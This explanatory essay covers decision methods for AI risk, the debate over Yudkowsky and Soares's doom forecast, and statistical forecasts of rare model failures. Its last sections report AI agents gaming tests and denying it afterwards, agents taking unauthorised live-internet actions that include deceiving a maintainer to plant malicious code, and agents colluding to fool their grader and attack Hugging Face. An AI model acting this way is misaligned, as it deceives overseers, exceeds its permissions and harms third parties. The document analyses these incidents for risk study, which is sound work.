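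Buchak offers a compromise between maximin and expected value, in which a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability and still count the good ones. For example, such a person might weight the better outcome by the square of its probability. If AI has a 60% chance of proving benign, that future gets a weight of 36% and the dangerous one gets 64%. Under this rule, the staged law is best when the probability of danger is between about 3% and 29%, so an official who puts it at 40% should choose the strict law. Unlike the official who uses maximin, she would change her mind if the loss from that law in a benign future rose to 29.

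Buchak thinks governments should be cautious in this way about climate change. She argues that when we choose for other people and don't know how they feel about risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this rule is a better basis for the precautionary principle than pessimism whenever we can't assign exact probabilities. Her method needs probabilities, though, so it can't help someone who has none.

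### Robust decision making

With only two futures and three options, an official can fill in the table by hand. Robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, applies a similar idea to hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts list the options and what people want from them, then use a computer to test each option under many combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which an option fails, revise the option to cope with them, and test it again.

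RAND researchers used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. They found that its long-term plan was most likely to fail if rainfall dropped sharply, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. The planners didn't need to agree on a climate forecast to see that saving and recycling more water early would make the plan less vulnerable.

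The same steps would expose a weakness in the staged law. Its loss of 36 in a dangerous future depends on tests giving a warning early enough for the government to add restrictions. Suppose that without such a warning the staged law's loss would be 90, while the strict law's would still be 30. The staged law's greatest regret would then be 60. The government could revise it by immediately barring agents from power grid controls, where a first failure might be disastrous, and leaving the other restrictions for later. If the revised law's losses were 6 in the benign future, 34 in the dangerous future with a warning and 38 in the one without, its greatest regret would be 8, compared with 10 for the strict law.

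Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to worry about warnings that come late. Closing borders contains a virus much better before it has spread than afterwards, even though officials know less about the virus early on. Kolt and colleagues think faults in widely used AI systems could spread in a similar way. They also note that the EU's AI Act lets officials change the list of high-risk systems, but that it is unclear what information would lead them to do so. They don't think this vagueness is necessarily a defect, since nobody can anticipate every case. But it is a problem for a law meant to tighten in stages, because a government that hasn't decided what would trigger the next stage may still be debating the question when the danger arrives.

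Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each would state what would make it act and what it would then do. Some might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that planners widely use robust decision making for climate and disaster risks, but that its suitability for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They don't think cost-benefit analysis is a safe alternative, because it works poorly when uncertainty is high or when harms are hard to quantify.

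The simulation itself is likely to be difficult. Water planners have decades of rainfall records and a good understanding of how water moves through the ground, but nobody has a comparable model of how future AI agents will behave or how companies will use them. If the analysts leave out a way for agents to fail, running the simulation more times won't reveal it.

The results are also easy to misread as probabilities. A law that fails in 40 out of 1,000 futures doesn't necessarily have a 4% chance of failing, because the analysts decided how many futures of each kind to include. Someone still has to judge whether the 40 bad futures are likely enough to matter, but this may be easier than the original judgement. Officials who can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe may be able to say whether tests would probably give a year's warning of one.

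### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt estimates of the probability of extinction, but they still recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Xavier similarly advises public agencies not to base their rules for AI on a single forecast of progress up to 2030.

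A sensible test for deciding what to do first is whether a measure is better than doing nothing in every future considered. Suppose a programme to fix flaws in hospitals' software would save 2 units more than it costs in a benign future, because it also stops ordinary criminals, and would reduce the loss in a dangerous future from 100 units to 80. The programme is better than doing nothing in both futures, and we can see this without estimating how likely either one is.

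But a policy can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still be far from enough if the risk is high. The software programme is a better choice than the staged law only if the probability of danger is below 12%. At 30%, its expected loss is 22.6 units, against 13.6 for the staged law. Yet the staged law fails their test because it loses 4 units if AI proves benign. A government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile at a negligible risk will choose the same level of protection whether it puts the risk at 30% or nearly zero.

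A government can both repair hospital software and pass a staged law. Whether the law is worth adding depends on how probable the danger is and how much of it the repairs have already removed, so probability still matters for any measure that would have drawbacks if the danger never materialised.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute the numbers. They think restricting AI development would make a catastrophe more likely, partly because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less prepared. If they are right about the strict law, its loss in a dangerous future might be above 100, and all three officials would reject it.

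But the resilience they prefer would also have to work against much more capable systems. Repairing known flaws in a hospital's software helps against a criminal who uses AI to find them, but it helps much less if an AI system can find new flaws faster than the hospital can repair them.

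## The view that an outcome can be known without the path to it

Some people think we can be confident that advanced AI would end in disaster, although nobody can describe beforehand how it would happen. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. They don't claim to know when anyone will build one or how it would kill us.

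### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's official online supplement, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions. In 1939, he warned the United States about nuclear weapons. It was easy to predict that they were possible but hard to predict when they would arrive, and Szilard couldn't have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

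People who hold this view think it applies to AI, and that experts have repeatedly misjudged the timing. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Superforecasters, who consistently win forecasting tournaments, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and this happened in July 2025.

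Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes hard predictions, or "calls", from easy ones. Hard calls are chaotic, because small changes in the world could completely change the answer. Easy calls are about where a system will end up whatever route it takes. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can follow its molecules, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you, though you can't foresee its moves.

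Yudkowsky had used chess this way in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either man in any position. He still expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won. This is a real prediction, because a draw or a loss for Kasparov would refute it.

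In the same essay, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. A commenter compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because the thermostat corrects for changes in the weather.

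In all these cases, the forecaster knows the goal. If the friend were secretly a kidnapper, his skill as a driver would make Yudkowsky more likely to miss his flight. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want. They expect it to have strange goals that nobody intended, so they have to argue that almost any such goal would lead to the same outcome. Their reason is that power and resources are useful for nearly every purpose, and a system that wanted something else would have little reason to keep people around.

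### Does the forecast meet the conditions?

An outcome forecast is sound when many paths lead to the same end, when the end doesn't depend on details the forecaster can't see, and when she has tested her model on similar cases. The ice cube forecast meets all three conditions. The forecast that an insurer will fail if it charges less than its average claim comes close, but the outcome might depend on an unseen detail, such as a rich parent company that could rescue it.

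Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable case that many paths lead to the outcome they forecast. A third of their book tells the story of Sable, an AI that secretly steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. As Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they offer the story only as an example. Showing that one step wouldn't work therefore does little to weaken their forecast if Sable could have taken another route. If ten independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 65% chance that at least one worked. But if all ten required the AI to copy itself to an outside computer, and it had only a 10% chance of doing that, the chance that any route worked could be no higher than 10%.

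People who hold this view also have to assume that many kinds of training would produce dangerous goals. MIRI argues that most possible goals are bad for people. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* parodies this kind of reasoning by arguing that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number of children is a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and almost all such numbers are above a million. Counting the possibilities works for a lottery because a machine draws the balls at random, but developers don't draw an AI's goals that way. They may still fail to produce the goals they want, though we can't work out how often from the number of possible bad goals.

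Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument is an analogy with evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) replies that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test a model and change it. The analogy shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it can't show that engineers would fail to notice and correct this.

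The second condition, that details don't matter, is the weakest part of the case. Even in chess, the better player's victory depends on the starting position, and players of unequal strength sometimes even up the game by removing the stronger player's queen. Kraus describes several ways to put an AI at a similar disadvantage. Companies could guard their models more carefully, laboratories could make it harder to obtain a virus, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more capable one writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either. That answer holds only if they are right about how hard it is to control an AI's goals.

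Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor model because wars and elections may be too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict or control. This is a good objection to a plan that needs everything to go right, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could adjust its plan along the way, as a driver does when a road is closed.

The kind of goal matters too. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directed" can mean different things. Companies want agents that finish their tasks, but an agent can do this competently without wanting to control everything that might affect the task. A coding agent that tries hard to fix a bug and then stops is goal-directed in the sense customers pay for. The book's forecast requires something closer to an agent that would seize control of everything that might affect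 its success.

Confident forecasts of outcomes have failed because of details they left out. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He relied on a simple model in which population was growing faster than the food supply. But farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more, and famine on that scale never came.

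*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is the most useful guide to the third condition, testing on similar cases. In it, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four co-authors apply to the book a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding. They note that licensing authorities routinely approve systems that nobody has built yet, because they can draw on earlier designs and mature theory. Neither exists for superintelligence, so nobody can check the forecast, or even the argument for it, against experience. That leaves analogy, the history of comparable changes and theoretical argument, which experts can judge only by the quality of the reasoning.

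Some evidence comes from weaker systems. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Barrett and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a trained system's goals can differ from its developers' goals in new conditions, but they add that people dispute whether it applies to language models. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review from an AI company, criticises the book for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence. That is harsh, since no one can run the decisive experiment safely, but the forecast does lack the kind of evidence we have for Stockfish, which we can be sure will win because it has already beaten so many people.

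### What should happen in the middle

Critics also object that someone who knows where a process will end can usually say something about the middle. A scientist who forecasts the climate in 2100 can't predict next month's weather, but she has forecasts of the climate in 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be a week earlier, and someone who predicted that millions would catch a new virus within five months had a figure for the second month. If AI is heading for catastrophe, the critics argue, Yudkowsky and Soares should be able to name something we will see beforehand that a more optimistic person wouldn't expect.

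One reply is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying within that minute, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Leonardo da Vinci likewise guessed that people could fly, because birds can, without foreseeing what an aeroplane would look like.

The reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. The theory that predicts the atom will decay also predicts that, of a million such atoms, about half will be left after one minute and a quarter after two. So a forecaster may be unable to answer many questions about the path to an outcome, but should be able to answer some if the theory behind the forecast is well understood.

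Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions that people can check on existing systems. It implies that AI will keep getting more capable as developers use more data and computing power, that developers won't be able to read a system's goals from its internal numbers, and that systems trained to succeed will tend to seek power as a means to other ends. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 seems to fit the last prediction, but it also fits Heidy Khlaaf's explanation that OpenAI neglected basic engineering.

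Yudkowsky has also made at least one good forecast about the path. In an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, he put the chance that AI would master Olympiad problems by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano put it below 4%. The gold medals of July 2025 were at least four times as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's. This is evidence about the speed of progress, not about whether AI will kill anyone. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* favourably, says that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares did and that the least he can do is update his views. He also planned to debate Soares on a crucial premise of the book, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

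The theory is hardest to test on highly capable systems, where it matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, to behave well until it is confident of winning. Barrett and colleagues accept this as a simplification that is true enough to reason with. Pessimists and optimists therefore both predict good behaviour from a capable system, so good behaviour is only weak evidence for either side. It is still some evidence, because if catching an AI hiding its aims would make the pessimists' view more likely, a long and competent search that finds nothing must make it somewhat less likely.

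Yudkowsky and Soares say such searches can't settle the matter, because an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. Kraus doubts that the two situations will be so sharply separated. Developers may learn from small failures and carry their methods forward if each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, but they may not be able to if capability jumps suddenly, as it did between chimpanzees and humans.

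### What is allowed and what is prohibited

Yudkowsky proposed a more modest way of thinking about the future in another 2008 essay, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He tries to ask "Is this possibility allowed to happen, or is it prohibited?" rather than what will happen. He says that few claims about the future should seem forced, because the future is hard to predict. He also tests how strongly he believes a prediction by asking whether he would worry about having to write an excuse if it failed, though this doesn't establish whether his confidence is justified.

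A commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that an AI could suddenly improve itself beyond human control, and then treated this as proof that it would. The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is open to the same objection. They have described one way a catastrophe could happen, which is enough to show that it is possible. But to show that everyone dies, they need to rule out every future in which people survive.

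Kraus describes a future in which AI systems capable enough to help with alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, are still safe enough to use. He finds this hard to rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. If both claims are true, Kraus's future is almost impossible. But people often recognise a good answer they couldn't have found themselves, as mathematicians do when they check a proof. Many small contributions from weaker systems might also add up to a solution.

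### Four claims

Barrett and colleagues divide the book's argument into four claims, all of which have to be true.

| Claim | What it means | How it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce superintelligence | Progress stalls before that point |
| Unaligned | Its goals don't protect human survival | Engineers find and correct dangerous goals |
| Overpowering | It can escape containment and defeat humanity | Security and other AI systems hold it back |
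| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, with no usable warning | Smaller failures give people time to act |

Suppose someone thinks each of the four claims is 80% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. She could be fairly confident of every claim and still think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

The statement "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" doesn't depend on the first claim, because it is only about what happens if somebody succeeds. If each of the other three claims is given a probability of 80%, multiplying them gives 51%. Whether superintelligence is reachable still matters when a government decides how much to give up to prevent it.

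As with Bates's six steps, the result changes if the claims are connected, and these probably are. A sudden jump in capability would make it harder to correct the AI's goals, to contain it and to get a warning. Suppose a sudden jump and gradual progress are equally likely, and each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true after a jump and a 65% chance otherwise. Each claim is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all four are true rises from 41% to 50%. If the claims were always true or false together, that chance would be 80%. If they tended to exclude each other, it could be as low as 20%.

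A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog of committing it. He had argued that if things have to go wrong at each of five stages, even a 90% chance at each gives an overall chance of only 59%, and an 80% chance at each gives about a third. He replies that his figure for each stage already assumes that things went wrong at the others. If he has done this, his multiplication is correct however closely the stages are connected, and his critics should dispute the figures instead. But people often forget to make this assumption. For example, someone who imagines an AI that has already outwitted its developers should probably think it more likely to outwit everyone else.

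Pessimists can commit the same fallacy. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change when an AI becomes powerful, and that people won't cope with all of them on the first try. If the chance of coping with each is 95%, the chance of coping with all 24 is only 29%. The optimist points out that pessimists criticise this same form of reasoning. One good safety method might deal with most of the changes, and one mistaken assumption might spoil every safeguard.

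### From a catastrophe to a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to sign a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it. Barrett and colleagues find that the case for this treaty depends on two more claims, which the book argues "far less fully": that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. If each of these is also 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is right falls to 26%.

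That figure isn't the chance that signing the treaty would be a good decision. A treaty might be better than doing nothing even if some other measure were better still, and a 41% risk of extinction would justify very burdensome precautions if they worked. Yudkowsky and Soares can make a strong case on expected value even if extinction isn't an easy call. Kraus, who thinks near-certainty is premature, agrees that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

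Barrett and colleagues list several alternatives that the book's framing of the question leaves out. A country might act alone, or researchers might develop safer ways of training AI. People might also use AI well short of superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, for example by making biological weapons. A treaty does have precedents, though, in the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

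The claim that governments must act now is especially awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because they say the timing of superintelligence is hard to predict. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they write that it might arrive soon or might be a decade away. They argue that people have to act without knowing the date, and that the evidence already more than justifies an aggressive international response. This is a good argument for preparing a treaty immediately. Whether to begin a ban immediately depends on how likely superintelligence is in the next few years, because each year of a ban has drawbacks and another year of research might produce a safer method.

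Barrett and colleagues point out that either decision could be reversed. A country that signed could later withdraw and start developing AI again, and a country that refused could sign later. But the country that refused could sign only if it still had time, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a reliable warning that time is running out.

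## Whether behaviour can be forecast in the aggregate

Comparing the probability of a failure with an action threshold requires an estimate of that probability. For an AI system, the obvious way to get one is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures. If a coding agent wrongly deletes files in 3% of its tasks, a few thousand test runs will give that rate fairly precisely. But the worst failures are usually too rare to appear in tests, so forecasters have to estimate their rates without having observed them.

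### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer runs its coding agent 10,000 times without a disaster. If each run independently has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number n of clean runs, the same calculation gives an approximate upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

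p = 3/n

Under the rule of three used in statistics, after 10,000 runs without a disaster, the true disaster rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. The highest rate in that range would mean 300,000 disasters in a billion uses. To lower the upper limit to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion runs without a disaster.

The rule requires fewer test runs for ordinary faults. A hospital that can tolerate one failed task in 200 needs 600 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent meets that standard, provided the runs resemble the hospital's own work.

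Engineers encountered the same limit with aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered flight software that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this on one computer would take about 340,000 years of testing by the rule of three. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the aircraft would be in danger only if the versions failed together. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together only once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. But separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that they haven't would take as much testing as before.

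Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if you start with no idea of a system's failure rate and watch it run for some time without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. On that assumption, after 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next billion will all be clean is about one in 100,000. A developer who already has good reason to think the agent is safe can be more optimistic, but then most of her confidence comes from that reason rather than from the tests.

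### Estimating the worst case from near misses

Counting failures discards information, because two requests may both get a safe answer in a test even though one had a one-in-ten chance of getting a dangerous answer and the other a one-in-ten-million chance. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test request's elicitation probability (its chance of getting a dangerous answer) and use the highest values to forecast what will happen with many more requests. Hydrologists similarly use the highest water levels of the past 50 years to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 500 years. Both methods rely on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

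Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S is the share of requests with a score above ψ, they assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a batch of n requests, the worst one should be near the level that only one request in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and read off the score. Converted back into a probability, the forecast is

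−ln p = c/nᵏ

where c and k are constants that follow from a and b.

For example, suppose one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
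|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Even if the developer in this example has never seen a dangerous answer in ordinary testing, she can forecast that 100,000 requests will probably include one that produces a dangerous answer about once in every 50 times it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base versions of both, from before Anthropic trained them to be assistants. They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

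The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a geometric average of more than 3,000 times. But most of the probabilities were so small that even errors of this size came to less than two percentage points.

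A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives developers false confidence. Jones and colleagues' method, which fits a line to the highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one specific harmful answer from up to 500,000 requests. With 1,000 test requests, their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

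They then tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some of the answers involved the model gaining power, avoiding being shut down, or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not. There the errors were 14 and 18 points. A model with tools and several hours to work may also behave differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

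Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of requests used to make them. They think the line could be extended to billions of requests, but the forecast would then depend heavily on a slope fitted to ten points. In the example above, the forecast for a billion requests is 29%. If −ln p fell by a tenth with each tenfold increase after the first 1,000 requests, instead of by a quarter, the forecast would be 2.5%. A developer who would act whether the figure was 2.5% or 29% can still use the forecast.

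### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

Elicitation probabilities are slow to measure, because a rare answer may appear only after thousands of tries. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model can word the same information in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a more efficient way to count all the harmful answers. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. A pollster does much the same when she interviews extra members of a small minority and gives each of them less weight in the national result. The method needed between a tenth and a twentieth as many samples as plain counting.

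For comparison, they also counted harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download, without any tricks to get round the models' training, and collected 10,000 answers to each request. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

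Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A tester could have repeated the original question for weeks and learned little about what users would see.

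To forecast the worst case over many requests, let F(τ) be the share of requests whose chance of a harmful answer is no higher than some level τ. If a batch contains n requests drawn independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Suppose that 99.9% of requests have at most a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance that a batch contains at least one riskier request is about 10% for 100 requests, 63% for 1,000, and nearly 100% for 10,000.

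Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close at every level they tried. But the test was fairly easy because they divided the rewordings at random. Nearly every question probably had versions in both parts, so the forecast was about new wordings of familiar questions. The formula also can't forecast risks above the highest one in the test. If no tested request exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of requests. Forecasting above that level requires a fitted tail like that of Jones and colleagues.

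Another difficulty is that an AI model judged which answers were harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable enough model might misbehave in ways its judge doesn't notice. They also tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. An agent that works for days can do harm through a long series of steps that each look harmless.

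### When the conditions change

All these methods assume no distribution shift between the test and real use. Jones and colleagues say they studied a change in the number of requests, not in their kind. They hope that past requests will often resemble future ones, but note that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it as it improves. An insurer has the same problem if it sets premiums from the records of suburban commuters and then sells most of its policies to motorcycle couriers.

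The instructions and software around a model can greatly change its behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems that are off limits. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. An estimate for OpenAI's own laboratory based on customers' use could therefore have been 100 times too low.

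The difference between two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, is harder to explain away. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra is also significantly less likely to take harmful actions without permission in realistic web browsing and office work.

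The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking when it counted how often each model completed a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install). Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were off limits. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

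Both results can be right, because the tests counted different things under different conditions. Someone with only OpenAI's test would forecast that replacing Sol with Astra solves the problem, while someone with only AISI's would forecast that it makes the problem more than four times as common. More runs of either test wouldn't settle which forecast to use. A hospital would have to judge which test, if either, resembled its own work.

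Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and recent evidence on how often they recognise one is hard to interpret. After an incident in July 2026, AISI found a "mixed picture" of whether its agents thought they were in a fictional exercise.

### How often and how badly

That incident is a useful test of aggregate forecasting because AISI had published a relevant rate a week earlier. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for hacking ability sometimes tried to cheat by taking an action that was forbidden or outside the task. Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI asked afterwards, the models often didn't admit it.

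On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

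Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, roughly what one might have guessed from the earlier cheating rates. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cheating rates included misbehaviour inside the test, the later count covered only actions on the live internet, and some of the models were different. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this exercise would probably be between 4% and 15%.

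But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single line of activity by one agent. So the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent runs would, and if that agent had acted differently, the count might have been much lower.

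The average also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from a single run of Sol, out of 35 (3%). In the earlier cheating tests, Sol had been worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5.

AISI admits that it did not anticipate how serious the behaviour would be. Its definition of cheating covered everything from fairly mild shortcuts to deceiving a stranger to plant malicious code, so a rate for the whole category doesn't show how bad the worst case will be. Similarly, an insurer needs to know how large claims will be, as well as how many to expect, before it can set a premium. The formulas of Jones and Angell can help only if somebody has first defined the serious behaviour and built a test in which it could occur.

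The conditions in AISI's exercise were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. OpenAI points out in its own account that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, though agents misbehaved in some runs without the mistake too. AISI therefore says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

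### Agents that affect one another

The break-in at Hugging Face tested a different assumption, that what happens in one run doesn't depend on the others. OpenAI let three independent researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises in early July. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and within a week they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

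Most of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. They worked together to fool the program they expected to mark their answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some took risks to help the others, even though those risks were likely to make them fail their own exercise.

Suppose OpenAI had tested the agents one at a time and found that one in 1,000 tried to attack an outside company. Treating 20,000 agents as independent, it would have forecast about 20 attackers and put the chance of 700 at practically zero. But whether an agent joined in depended heavily on whether it had found the others. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

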